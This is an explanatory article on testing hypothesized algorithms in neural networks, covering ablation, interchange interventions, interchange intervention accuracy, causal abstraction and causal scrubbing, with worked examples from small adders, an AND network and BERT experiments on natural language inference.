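# Testing hypothesized algorithms in neural networks with causal scrubbing and interchange interventions

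## From locating components to testing an algorithm

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing test whether a neural network computes its outputs by a particular algorithm. Both are methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. A researcher writes down the suspected algorithm, runs the network while replacing some of its internal values with values computed on a different input, and checks whether the output is what the algorithm implies.

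The need for such tests comes from how people make networks. Developers design a training procedure, which then sets a huge number of numerical parameters that nobody chose by hand. Anyone with access to the network can read all of them. In that sense, a complete causal account of the network already exists, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. But that account consists of arithmetic on long vectors, which gives nobody much understanding. Geiger and colleagues instead want an account at what David Marr, a pioneer of computational neuroscience, called the algorithmic level, which describes the steps between input and output in coarser terms than the individual operations.

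Guessing those steps from behaviour is risky. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of modular addition, in which two numbers are added and only the remainder after division by a fixed number is kept. A person might add the digits and carry. A small network that had learned the task instead used a method based on Fourier transforms, which express numbers through waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

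### The parts of a network

Each part of a network turns the numbers it receives into a vector, called its activation on that input. The network's computational graph has a node for every part and an arrow wherever one part's output feeds another. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats this graph as a causal graph, in which every part is a link between the input and the output. The graph is unusually well suited to experiments because researchers can measure any activation exactly and set it to any value, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

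Most current work concerns transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to that vector twice:

- Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it can draw on, and adds in a weighted mixture of what it finds there.
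- An MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") then applies the same nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately.

The residual stream at any layer is therefore a sum. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as the initial vector for the token plus the output of every attention and MLP layer so far, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Because it is a sum, a researcher can easily replace the term that a single head contributed and then run the rest of the computation.

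### Patching, and three ways to knock out a part

That operation is called activation patching. The researcher runs the network on an input and scores the output with a single number, such as how much higher the network rates the right answer than a wrong one. The researcher then repeats this on the same input but overwrites one component's activation with a reference value, and the network recomputes everything downstream. The component's effect is the first score minus the second. According to Mueller and colleagues, work by Jesse Vig and others in 2020 popularised this kind of score for neurons and attention heads, and many later studies have tried to trace behaviours to specific components in the same way. The components that matter and the connections between them form a subgraph called a circuit.

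Replacing a component's activation with a reference value to knock the component out is called ablation, by analogy with studies of brain lesions. Three kinds are common. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with its value on another input drawn at random from the dataset. A fourth kind adds random noise, which may have no effect if the activation is much larger than the noise. If the behaviour survives, the researcher concludes that the component "doesn't matter", but what that means depends on the kind of ablation.

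Zero ablation assumes that zero is a neutral value, but usually nothing in training makes it one. For example, suppose one component outputs 10 on every input and a later component subtracts that 10. The first component carries no information about the input, yet setting its output to zero makes every answer wrong.

Mean ablation gets this case right, since the mean is 10. It has trouble with a component that outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. The mean is 0, which the component never produces, so training didn't constrain how later parts respond to it. Suppose the network estimates some quantity, and a 0 here happens to raise its estimates. The ablation will seem to do harm on data where the estimates are already too high and to help where they are too low, even though the component could be irrelevant in both cases.

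Both methods also hold the component at a constant value, which can make a component the network uses look unused. A network trained with dropout, which switches parts off at random during training, may contain a backup that takes over when a component is zeroed, so performance holds up.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the series of posts that introduced the method of that name, argues that when people say a component doesn't matter, the sensible claim to test is that the behaviour may depend on the distribution of values the component produces, but not on which input produced them. The stronger claim, that the network never uses the activation, would require the behaviour to stay the same even if the activation were overwritten with enormous numbers. Hardly any component of a real network would pass that test, and nobody wants to test that claim. Resampling tests the weaker claim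 directly. Every replacement is a value that the component does output, and over many draws the values appear in their usual proportions, so resampling removes only their connection to the current input. The constant 10 stays 10, and the ±1 component still produces +1 and −1.

For a single component this seems clearly the better choice, but it has limits. The result holds only for the dataset that supplied the replacements. For example, a component that tracks a text's language will look irrelevant if every text is in English. Also, although the network normally produces each activation individually, activations from two different inputs may form a combination that it never produces by itself.

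### Why a list of parts leaves the algorithm open

A researcher can know exactly which components matter without knowing what each one computes. Suppose two networks each add three numbers, x, y and z, and each outputs the sum of two internal parts, P and Q. In the first network, P computes x + y and Q passes along z, so the network computes (x + y) + z. In the second, P passes along x and Q computes y + z, so the network computes x + (y + z).

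On the input (1, 3, 5), both networks output 9. Zeroing P makes the first network output 5 and the second output 8. Zeroing Q makes the first output 4 and the second output 1. All four answers are wrong, and mean or resampling ablation would spoil the answers too. Ablation therefore gives the same finding for both networks, which is that P and Q both matter.

The difference between 5 and 8 does contain the answer, but a researcher who is ranking components by how much damage their removal does has no use for it. To use it, the researcher has to move from locating components to testing an algorithm, which means saying beforehand what P is supposed to hold and working out what the output should be if P held something else.

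Geiger and colleagues show formally that a causal graph needs only three variables to represent an ablation experiment: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the ablation took place. The graph has no variable for the concept under study or for the values it might take. An ablation can therefore give evidence that a network uses a concept, but it doesn't show how the network uses it.

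The same gap appears in trained networks, at least in tiny ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its sub-networks and check which ones compute XOR on their own. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, with some activations standing for 0 and others for 1. They counted a reading as valid only if translating the neurons' values into 0s and 1s and then applying the gate gave the same result as letting the network compute the next value and translating that.

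In an experiment by Méloux and colleagues, many different sub-networks computed XOR perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. They call this approach, in which the researcher finds the parts first and interprets them afterwards, "where-then-what". The alternative, "what-then-where", starts from a candidate algorithm and searches the network for its variables. The experiment shows that even a perfect circuit found by exhaustive search can leave the algorithm undecided, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with circuits in large language models.

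### What a test needs

The two adders are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input in the domain, regardless of their intermediate steps. Comparing their outputs therefore can't tell them apart. Extensional equivalence depends on the domain. For example, squaring a number and leaving it unchanged are different operations, but they are extensionally equivalent if the only inputs are 0 and 1.

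To get at the steps in between, a tester has to supply four things. The first is a hypothesized algorithm, which is a small graph of named variables and the functions that compute them. For the first adder it might have a variable S, equal to x + y, a variable w, equal to z, and an output equal to S + w. Next comes an alignment, the stated pairing of the algorithm's variables with parts of the network: here S goes with P, and w with Q. (Redwood Research calls this the correspondence.)

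A basic alignment only specifies which part corresponds to which variable, not how P encodes S. In a real network, P's activation might be a vector of hundreds of numbers with no obvious relation to the sum. The tester can give P the value that stands for S = 9 without decoding the vector, by running the network on an input where x + y is 9 and copying P's activation from that run.

The tester also needs a rule for choosing replacements, which differs between the two methods. An interchange intervention can take its replacement from any other input, and the tester makes the same swap in the algorithm to find the expected output. Causal scrubbing takes replacements only from inputs that are interchangeable under the hypothesis, so the network's behaviour should not change if the hypothesis is correct. Finally, the tester needs a measure of agreement, such as the share of swaps after which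 the network and the algorithm give the same output, or how much of the network's performance remains after the replacements.

Such a test is harder to pass when the hypothesis is more specific, meaning that it claims more about intermediate steps and therefore permits more replacements. At one extreme, a hypothesis might say only that the output depends somehow on x, y and z. This is true of both adders, and no replacement can count against it because it permits none.

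Another hypothesis is that P's activation affects the output only by carrying the sum x + y. The inputs (1, 3, 5) and (2, 2, 7) have the same x + y, so replacing P's activation on the first input with its activation on the second should leave the output unchanged. In the first adder, the output stays at 9. In the second adder, P now supplies a 2 instead of a 1, and the output rises to 10. This single swap shows that the hypothesis is false of the second adder.

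A researcher could also claim something about how P computes the sum, which would permit more replacements upstream of P and give the hypothesis more ways to fail. When Redwood Research tested its own explanations, their scores dropped as the researchers specified in more detail how a network computed the features it used. A vague hypothesis can score well simply because it permits almost no replacements, so a score means little unless we know how specific the hypothesis was.

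Redwood Research also lets the tester redraw the network's graph in any extensionally equivalent form, meaning any form that gives the same outputs on the dataset. For instance, the tester might split an MLP layer's output into the value a simple formula predicts and the remaining error, then claim that only the predicted value matters. The split doesn't change the network's outputs, but it gives the formula its own node in the graph, so the tester can run swaps on it.

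### Where the two methods came from

Interchange interventions grew out of work by Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and others at Stanford. The Stanford AI Lab traces this work to a 2020 paper, which used an early version of the analysis on transformers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Papers in 2021 and 2022 developed the theory and applied the method to harder language problems and to computer vision. The underlying idea, causal abstraction, is older and not specific to neural networks. It concerns when a coarse causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one, and researchers have also applied it to weather patterns and human brains.

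Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in December 2022. It objected that researchers judged their explanations by improvised standards. For example, one team would edit some neurons and check whether the model repeated the edited fact, while another would assemble six lines of evidence. Redwood Research wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a program automatically checks that code obeys a stated rule. It credited two main influences: a study of how the language model GPT-2 identifies which person in a sentence is the indirect object, and work at the Alignment Research Center on "heuristic explanations", arguments about a model's behaviour that later arguments can overturn.

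The two groups seem to have developed their methods largely independently. Under the Redwood post, one reader said causal scrubbing looked very similar to recent work from Stanford. Another replied that the algorithm was "pretty different", though the problem was related. A third thought the similarity went deeper, since both methods map a small graph onto the network and predict what happens when activations from other inputs replace the originals. Geiger and colleagues have since restated causal scrubbing in the language of causal abstraction. They observe that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the hypothesized algorithm and uses it only to decide which inputs may supply replacements.

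Researchers now tend to mention the two methods together. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe them as popular ways to check that a circuit is causally responsible for a behaviour, and as stronger evidence than observation alone. They are fairly cautious about the circuits themselves, reporting that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient for the behaviour all at once, and that a typical circuit explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

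## Interchange interventions: swapping a value and checking the predicted output

An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network and in the hypothesized algorithm, then compares the two outputs. The source input usually gives the variable a different value from the base input, so the test checks whether the network produces the specific new output that the algorithm implies, not just whether its output stays the same.

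Take again the hypothesis that a network adds three numbers by first computing S = x + y and then S + z. The alignment pairs S with one site in the network, L. A single test goes like this:

1. The tester picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7).
2. In the algorithm, S is 9 on the source input. Using that value in the base computation gives 9 + 3 = 12, which is the prediction.
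3. The tester runs the network on the source input and records the activation at L.
4. The tester runs the network on the base input, overwrites the activation at L with the recorded one, and lets the network recompute everything downstream.
5. If the network outputs 12, the swap succeeds.

Without a swap, the network outputs 6 on the base input and 16 on the source input, so it can't output 12 if the new activation has no effect or just switches the output to the source input's answer.

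Suppose the hypothesis is wrong and L holds y + z. The swap sets L to 5 + 7 = 12, the network adds the base input's x, which is 1, and the output is 13. If L holds only y, the output is 1 + 5 + 3 = 9. The three hypotheses about L predict different outputs, so one swap can distinguish them.

It doesn't separate all of them, though. A site that holds only x would also give 9, and one that holds x + z would also give 13, because x and y both rise by 3 between these two inputs. The source input (2, 4, 7) separates them all, because each combination of x, y and z that L might contribute to the sum leads to a different output, from 6 if L contributes nothing to 13 if it contributes all three. With this source input, the prediction for S = x + y is 9. A tester who chooses source inputs carelessly can run many swaps and still fail to tell two hypotheses apart.

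A match on one pair of inputs is only one piece of evidence, so the tester repeats the swap with other pairs, then tests the algorithm's other variable, which should hold z, at its own site. If no swap at a site changes the output, the tester can conclude that the site plays no role in the behaviour on those inputs.

Geiger (2023) points out in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* that the network's half of the procedure is the same operation as activation patching. The algorithm's half makes the procedure a test of a hypothesis. Geiger also distinguishes interchange interventions from methods that add noise to an activation or push it in a chosen direction, because interchange interventions only use activations that the network produces on real inputs.

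The procedure also differs from probing, in which researchers train a small model to read a variable off an activation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, by Geiger, Lu and colleagues, describes an adder with three hidden units. The first unit holds x + y, the second holds x + y + z, and the third holds z, but the output copies the second. A probe would recover x + y perfectly from the first unit. For one pair of inputs, an interchange intervention on that unit would leave the output at 6 instead of changing it to the predicted 12, because the network never uses the unit.

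### Interchange intervention accuracy

In large networks, some swaps usually succeed and others fail. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to measure partial success. Let A(b, s) be the algorithm's output on base input b when the variable has its value from source input s. Let N(b, s) be the network's output on b when the matching site has its activation from s. With n possible inputs,

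IIA = (1 / n²) × Σ [N(b, s) = A(b, s)]

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they aren't. Many networks output a probability for each possible answer, in which case the tester first takes the most probable answer as N(b, s).

The order of a pair matters because putting 9 into the computation for (1, 2, 3) is a different experiment from putting 3 into the computation for (4, 5, 7). If x, y and z are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. The swap changes nothing in the 1,000 pairs whose base and source are the same input, so these pairs, unlike the rest, test only whether the network gets the ordinary answer right.

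A network can give the right answer to every input and still have an imperfect IIA. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes AND, which is true only when both of its inputs, p and q, are true. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, the network has two hidden units:

- h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q
- h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so all four answers are correct.

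The hypothesis is that h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q. The test of h₁ uses a base input where only q is true and a source input where only p is true. When the source's h₁ value is swapped into the base run, the algorithm combines a true p with a true q and outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 and 0.5 to get 0.95, which is below its threshold of 1, so it outputs "false". Each true input also adds 0.05 to the other input's unit, and the sum passes 1 only with those additions. They are present whenever p and q are both true in an ordinary input, but they are missing after the swap because q is false in the source and p is false in the base.

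Each hidden unit has 16 ordered pairs, and 6 of the 32 swaps fail, so the IIA is 81.25 per cent. The researchers then made one small training update aimed at a failed swap. The update changed the 0.45 to about 0.50, made similarly small changes elsewhere, and raised the IIA to 100 per cent without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

An IIA is hard to interpret unless we know what a site with no role would score. On this task, a site that the network ignored completely would score 75 per cent, so an IIA of 81.25 per cent is only 6.25 points higher. When we swap p, half of the pairs have q false in the base input, so the right answer is "false" whatever p is. In half of the remaining pairs, p is the same in the base and the source, so the swap should not change the network's output either.

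### Causal abstraction

IIA measures how close a network comes to causal abstraction, a stricter relation between network and algorithm. Causal abstraction has several versions, and the most relevant here is constructive abstraction. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced it explicitly in 2019, although the idea was implicit in work going back at least to 1961. Geiger and colleagues give a form of the definition suited to neural networks in their 2025 paper.

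The method starts from an alignment that divides the network's neurons into separate groups. Each of the algorithm's variables gets one group, and any leftover neurons go into a group assigned to no variable. For each variable, a function translates its group's activations into a value of that variable. For instance, it might translate a vector of 200 numbers into "S = 9".

Together, these functions make up a map τ (tau), which translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. They also give a map ω (omega) for interventions: if somebody sets a group of neurons to the vector that means 9, the matching intervention on the algorithm sets S to 9. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

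τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

To get from an intervention on the network to a state of the algorithm, we can either intervene on the network and translate the resulting state, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm. Both methods must always give the same state. In mathematical terms, intervening and translating must commute.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives the example of a petition that passes if more than 49 of 99 people vote for it. The detailed model has a variable for each vote. The coarse model has variables only for the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 and for whether the petition passes.

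Suppose we set the first group's votes so that exactly 20 members vote yes. We can run the detailed model with those votes and then count, or we can set the first group's count to 20 in the coarse model. The result is the same whichever 20 members vote yes. If one member's vote counted double, the condition would fail, because two different sets of 20 yes voters could lead to different outcomes, while the coarse model represents both as 20.

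### What a swap test actually checks

Testing this condition directly on a trained network would require the translation functions, which are normally unknown. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by copying activations instead of decoding them. This defines the translation through examples, so whatever vector appears at L on the input (4, 5, 7) stands for S = 9.

A vector that no input produces therefore has no translation, so the test doesn't cover it. Two inputs can also produce the same activation at L even though S differs between them. No consistent translation then exists, and Geiger and colleagues (2025) treat the causal abstraction as failing for that alignment.

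Lorenz and Tull use the term "interchange abstraction" for a relation in which the commuting condition holds for activations that the network produces on some input, but not necessarily for any others. They present it as a weaker relation for cases where nobody can check the condition on arbitrary activations. The tester may swap several variables at once, each with its own source input. For example, the adder's S could come from one input and its z from another.

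Most experiments don't check even this much, because they compare only the final outputs after the swap, not every variable in the algorithm. A researcher writing on the Alignment Forum as Erik explains why. The tester can easily generate matching interventions by using the same source input for the network and the algorithm. But once the network has recomputed everything downstream of the swap, its later activations may be unlike any it produces on an ordinary input. Without an explicit translation function, it's unclear which values of the algorithm's later variables those activations represent. Final outputs need no translation, or only a simple one like picking the most probable answer.

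If a hypothesized algorithm includes steps that never affect its output, comparing outputs can't show that the network lacks those steps. This is one reason some false hypotheses pass the test.

Sources appear to disagree about what a perfect score means because they define causal abstraction differently. Geiger, Wu and colleagues write that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every pair of inputs is included and the IIA is 100 per cent. They reduce the algorithm to its input, one intermediate variable and its output, and their condition for abstraction compares only outputs, so a perfect IIA satisfies it automatically. Erik writes that abstraction doesn't follow, but has in mind the fuller condition, under which intermediate values must match too. A perfect IIA on each variable separately is also little evidence of what would happen if the tester swapped several of them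 together.

Researchers can check everything when the task is small enough. Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper uses a task with two pairs of shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The right output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second, and it outputs whether the two variables are equal.

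The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping either variable alone. Swapping both variables, each from its own source input, gives 531,441 combinations. The researchers wrote the network's weights by hand to implement the algorithm, and used code to confirm that the full commuting condition held in every case.

When the inputs are sentences or images, there are far too many pairs to test them all, so testers estimate IIA from a random sample, which can miss rare failures. If 1,000 randomly chosen swaps all succeed, the share of all swaps that fail could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

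### The first experiment: negation and word meaning

The earliest experiments were on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis, which here doesn't mean a hypothesis about a network). In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built 2,678 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair differed in a single word, and one of the two words was always more general than the other, like "plants" and "flowers".

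Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "The children are holding flowers" entails "the children are holding plants", but "the children are not holding plants" entails "the children are not holding flowers". The word "not" applied to the changed word in 1,202 of the pairs.

They studied BERT, a transformer with 12 layers. After training on a standard inference dataset, it got 94.4 per cent of the pairs without negation right but only 2.2 per cent of those with it, which suggests that it was treating both kinds in the same way. The researchers then trained it further on some of the negated pairs, and it reached 90 per cent on negated pairs whose changed words had not appeared in that extra training. The question was whether it now used the obvious algorithm, which has one intermediate variable:

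1. Work out which of the two changed words is more general, and store this as *lexrel*.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse *lexrel*.
3. Output the result.

For example, suppose the premise of the base input is about not seeing trees and the second sentence is about not seeing elms. Elms are trees, so the premise entails the second sentence. The source input goes from "pugs" to "dogs", so the more general word comes second. If we replace the base input's *lexrel* with the source input's value, the negation in the base input reverses that relation, and the answer should change from "entailment" to "neutral".

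The researchers considered 36 places where BERT might store *lexrel*, three positions in each of the 12 layers: the two changed words and a special token that BERT uses for classification. Probes could read *lexrel* at almost all 36, so they were little help in choosing one. The researchers tried random swaps at each place, picked the most promising place (the third layer, at the changed word in the second sentence), and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples.

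They looked for subsets of the examples within which every swap gave the predicted output, rather than reporting the share of all swaps that succeeded. A simple search found four large subsets, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would have been below one hundred-millionth. Each subset also contained many swaps that changed the network's answer, so the matches weren't just cases where the swap left the answer unchanged.

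This is strong evidence against chance, but the largest subset is under 4 per cent of the dataset, and the researchers selected it because it passed. It also included only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, so it wasn't a random cross-section. The phrase "partially embed" in the title of the 2020 paper seems about right. Geiger and colleagues also caution in the paper that larger subsets might exist. Their search wasn't exhaustive, BERT might store *lexrel* in different places for different inputs, and swapping a whole activation vector may be too coarse.

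### Quantifiers, and a network that failed

The next experiments, in 2021, used a much harder dataset called MQNLI. Its sentences come from templates that combine quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs. For example, the premise "every baker eats no bread" is paired with "no angry baker eats no bread", and the correct label is "contradiction". An algorithm from formal logic computed the labels. It works up a tree, finding the relation first between each pair of corresponding words, then between the phrases that contain them, and finally between the whole sentences.

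Geiger and colleagues trained two networks on this task. A version of BERT got 88.5 per cent of the test examples right, and a BiLSTM, an older design that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, got 46.3 per cent right.

The researchers tested 13 points in the tree separately, making a simpler algorithm for each. Each algorithm had one intermediate variable, such as the relation between the two sentences' object noun phrases (e.g. "stale bread" and "bread"), and used it to work out the final answer. For each algorithm, they tried dozens of places in the network. At each place, they ran swaps for all million ordered pairs from 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly.

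As in the earlier work, they measured success by the largest subset of examples on which the hypothesis held without exception. If each example is a dot, and a line joins two dots when the swap succeeds in both directions, this subset is the largest clique, meaning the largest group in which every dot is joined to every other. They also required at least one swap in the group to be "impactful", meaning that it changes the algorithm's output. Otherwise a site with no role could do well on examples where no swap should change the output.

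| Intermediate variable | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Relation between negations | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Relation between object adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Relation between subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |

*Largest subset on which the hypothesis held, as a share of 1,000 examples, for four of the 13 variables.*

The best result was for the object noun phrases, where the hypothesis held on 383 of the 1,000 examples at a site in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the premise's object. The BiLSTM never got above 2.5 per cent for any variable. That fits the idea that BERT did well because it had learned part of the logical algorithm. But the BiLSTM hadn't learned the task, so there was little reason to expect it to contain the algorithm, which makes the comparison less informative.

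The researchers also tested slightly different variables, made by adding a word to the noun-phrase relation or removing one or two. None beat 38.3 per cent, and the weakest reached only 8.8 per cent. But one that added the subject noun from the premise reached 37.2 per cent, only 11 examples in 1,000 below the original variable. The test therefore gives good evidence that this site carries something close to the relation between the object noun phrases, but much weaker evidence that it carries exactly that relation rather than a similar one.

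### Why IIA replaced the largest subset

On inputs in the largest subset, every swap at that site produces the output the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues chose this measure because its meaning is clear, and they argued that counting successful swaps lacked the same theoretical grounding. But finding the largest clique is computationally hard, the tester only learns which inputs belong to it after running the swaps, and a single failure is enough to exclude an example.

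The two measures can also differ widely. Suppose 10 per cent of swaps among 1,000 examples fail at random. The IIA is 90 per cent, but the largest subset with no failures would probably have only a few dozen members. The subset of 98 in the 2020 experiment therefore doesn't show that most swaps outside it failed. IIA is easy to estimate from a random sample and uses every swap in it, but it doesn't identify a set of inputs on which the algorithm holds exactly. It also doesn't require swaps to be impactful, so a site that the network ignores can score 75 per cent on the AND task.

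When Geiger and colleagues introduced IIA, they applied it to an image task as well as to language. Each input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. They hypothesized that each quarter of an early layer held the identity of the digit in the matching quarter of the grid. On the training data, a network with ordinary training had 99.1 per cent accuracy and an IIA of 88.8 per cent. On test data, where digits appeared in positions excluded from training, its accuracy was 0 and its IIA was 20.6 per cent. Because IIA can vary this much across inputs for the same network and alignment, it should always be reported with the inputs it covers.

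They also returned to MQNLI, this time with a variable for the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases, including their objects. They gave one version of BERT extra training examples, made by exchanging these phrases between sentences. It answered almost every test question correctly, but its IIA was very low. They trained another version directly to make the swaps succeed, and its accuracy and IIA were both close to 100 per cent when the variable's site was in the sixth layer or later.

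Despite its low score, the first version may have stored the variable somewhere else or spread it over several places. The researchers had fixed the site in advance, at the verb in the first sentence, and only the second version's training encouraged storing the relation there. A failed swap could mean that either the hypothesis or the alignment is wrong, and Stanford AI Lab describes the number of possible alignments in a modern network as astronomically large. Its researchers first used probes and similar tools to narrow down the candidates, then turned to methods that learn the alignment by training.

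## Causal scrubbing: replacing everything the hypothesis says can be replaced

An interchange intervention usually gives a variable a new value and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the network's performance unchanged, but it makes as many of them as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before, even though almost every activation now comes from some other input.

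### What a hypothesis consists of

Redwood Research defines a hypothesis as a triple, written (G, I, c):

- G is the network's computational graph, drawn in any form that gives the same outputs on the dataset.
- I is the interpretation, which is Redwood Research's name for the hypothesized algorithm. Its nodes compute things that people can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- c is the correspondence, which pairs each node of I with its own node of G. If one node feeds another in I, the matching nodes must also be connected in G.

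G normally has many nodes and connections with no match in I, and part of the hypothesis is that these don't matter for the behaviour under study.

In this framework, a "behaviour" is the average of some number over a dataset, so choosing the dataset is part of choosing the behaviour. For instance, a researcher studying how a language model continues repeated phrases could use only texts that contain some pair of tokens AB and end with another A, then measure how well the model predicts B. The number is usually the loss, which measures how bad the network's answer is. To include the loss in the graph, the researcher attaches the correct label to each input and makes the loss calculation the last node.

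The interpretation doesn't have to solve the task perfectly. If it is a rule of thumb that gives the wrong answer on some inputs, the hypothesis predicts that the network will get those inputs wrong too.

Redwood Research illustrates the method with an input of three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃. Three parts of the network, A, B and C, read the numbers and feed a fourth part, D, which produces the output. The hypothesis is that A computes whether z₁ > 3, B computes whether z₂ > 3, and D outputs "true" if at least one of these conditions holds. Under this hypothesis, C and z₃ don't affect the output.

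This hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement:

- Equivalent values: the tester can replace a part's activation with its activation on any input where the matching node of I has the same value. For example, z₁ is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one can stand in for its activation on the other.
- Unimportant inputs: if something feeds a part but shouldn't matter to it, the tester can take it from any input at all. This applies to the activation that D receives from C, and to the z₂ and z₃ that A receives.

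Many tests of circuits replace everything outside the circuit and leave the circuit itself alone. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, causal scrubbing replaces activations both inside and outside the circuit. The replacements inside the circuit let it test what each part represents, not just which parts matter.

### The algorithm

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. In this pseudocode, v is a node of I, c(v) is its match in G, and x is an input from the dataset:

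```
scrub(v, x):
    if v is an input node: return its value on x
    r = random input from the dataset
    for each node p that feeds c(v) in G:
        if p matches a node u that feeds v in I:
            new_x = random input on which u has the same value as on x
            value[p] = scrub(u, new_x)
        else:
            value[p] = activation of p on r
    return the result of running c(v) on these values
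```

The tester calls this function on the output node for many random inputs x and averages the results. If the output node calculates the loss, this average is called the scrubbed loss.

All the unimportant inputs to a given node come from the same random input, r. If each were sampled separately, the result would depend on how finely the researcher divided the graph into nodes. For example, an attention layer could be a single node or a dozen, one for each head, and a dozen separate samples would scramble it more thoroughly. Researchers can still choose to sample unimportant parts separately, which makes the hypothesis more specific.

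### One run from start to finish

Suppose the reference input, the one the run starts from, is (5, 6, 7), and its correct label is "true". One scrubbed run could go like this:

1. The algorithm needs an input on which D has the same value as on the reference, which is "true". It draws (2, 9, 1), which qualifies because 9 is greater than 3.
2. The replacements for A and B now have to agree with (2, 9, 1), not with the reference. For A, the algorithm draws (1, 8, 4), because neither 1 nor 2 is greater than 3.
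3. For B, it draws (0, 5, 9), because 5 and 9 are both greater than 3.
4. For C, any input will do, so it draws (7, 3, 3).
5. The network computes D from these three activations. If the hypothesis is right, A supplies "false" and B supplies "true", so D still answers "true".

Only z₁ should matter to A, so the algorithm keeps the 1 from (1, 8, 4) and takes the other two numbers from another random input. This checks that A ignores z₂ and z₃. The algorithm does the same for B, keeping only the 5 from B's input.

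A is "true" on the reference input but "false" in this run. The hypothesis permits this change because D depends only on whether at least one check succeeds. The run therefore tests the claim about D as well as the claims about A and B.

Now suppose that A really checks whether z₁ > 4. The two rules differ only when z₁ is 4, so the run above wouldn't reveal the mistake. A run that starts from (5, 1, 7), where D is "true" because of A alone, can reveal it. Suppose the algorithm draws (8, 2, 0) for D, then (4, 6, 1) for A and (9, 3, 2) for B. The hypothesis treats 4 and 8 as equivalent because both are greater than 3. But in the network, A gives "false" when z₁ is 4. B also gives "false", so D's answer changes from "true" to "false".

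The effect on the average depends on the correct labels. Suppose the three numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, and the correct label is "true" whenever z₁ > 4 or z₂ > 3. The intact network is then always right, while the scrubbed network is wrong in about 7.6 per cent of runs. Half of the errors are like the one above. The rest occur when the reference has z₁ = 4 and z₂ ≤ 3. The correct label is then "false", but the interpretation gives "true", so the algorithm draws replacements that usually make D "true".

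If the labels had followed the hypothesis, with a threshold of 3 for z₁, the network would have been wrong on 4 per cent of inputs both before and after scrubbing. The errors would have occurred on different inputs, but the average loss would have stayed the same, so the test would not have detected the mistake in the hypothesis.

### A separate copy of the input for each path

In the run above, A, B and C each ran on a different input. To picture this, we can redraw the graph as a tree, with a separate copy of the input for every path from input to output. Redwood Research calls this treeification. Replacing an activation in the tree is equivalent to replacing every copy of the input upstream of it, so a scrubbed run is an ordinary run of the tree on a mixture of inputs.

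This makes the most difference when the network uses a part's output in more than one place. Suppose a part P feeds both the final step and another part, Q, and Q also reads the input directly and feeds the final step. There are then three paths from input to output: through P alone, through P and then Q, and through Q alone.

In an ordinary run, P has a single activation, which goes to both Q and the final step. If a tester replaces the activations of P and Q with activations from two source inputs, the final step receives only those two, and the base input no longer affects the output. Swaps on the ordinary graph cannot make the output depend on more than two inputs.

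P has two copies in the tree, so the final step can receive P's activation on one input while Q combines P's activation on a second input with what it reads directly from a third. This lets the researcher test more detailed claims, such as that Q uses one feature of P's activation and the final step uses a different one. A false hypothesis may also fail on these mixtures of three inputs, which swaps on the ordinary graph never produce.

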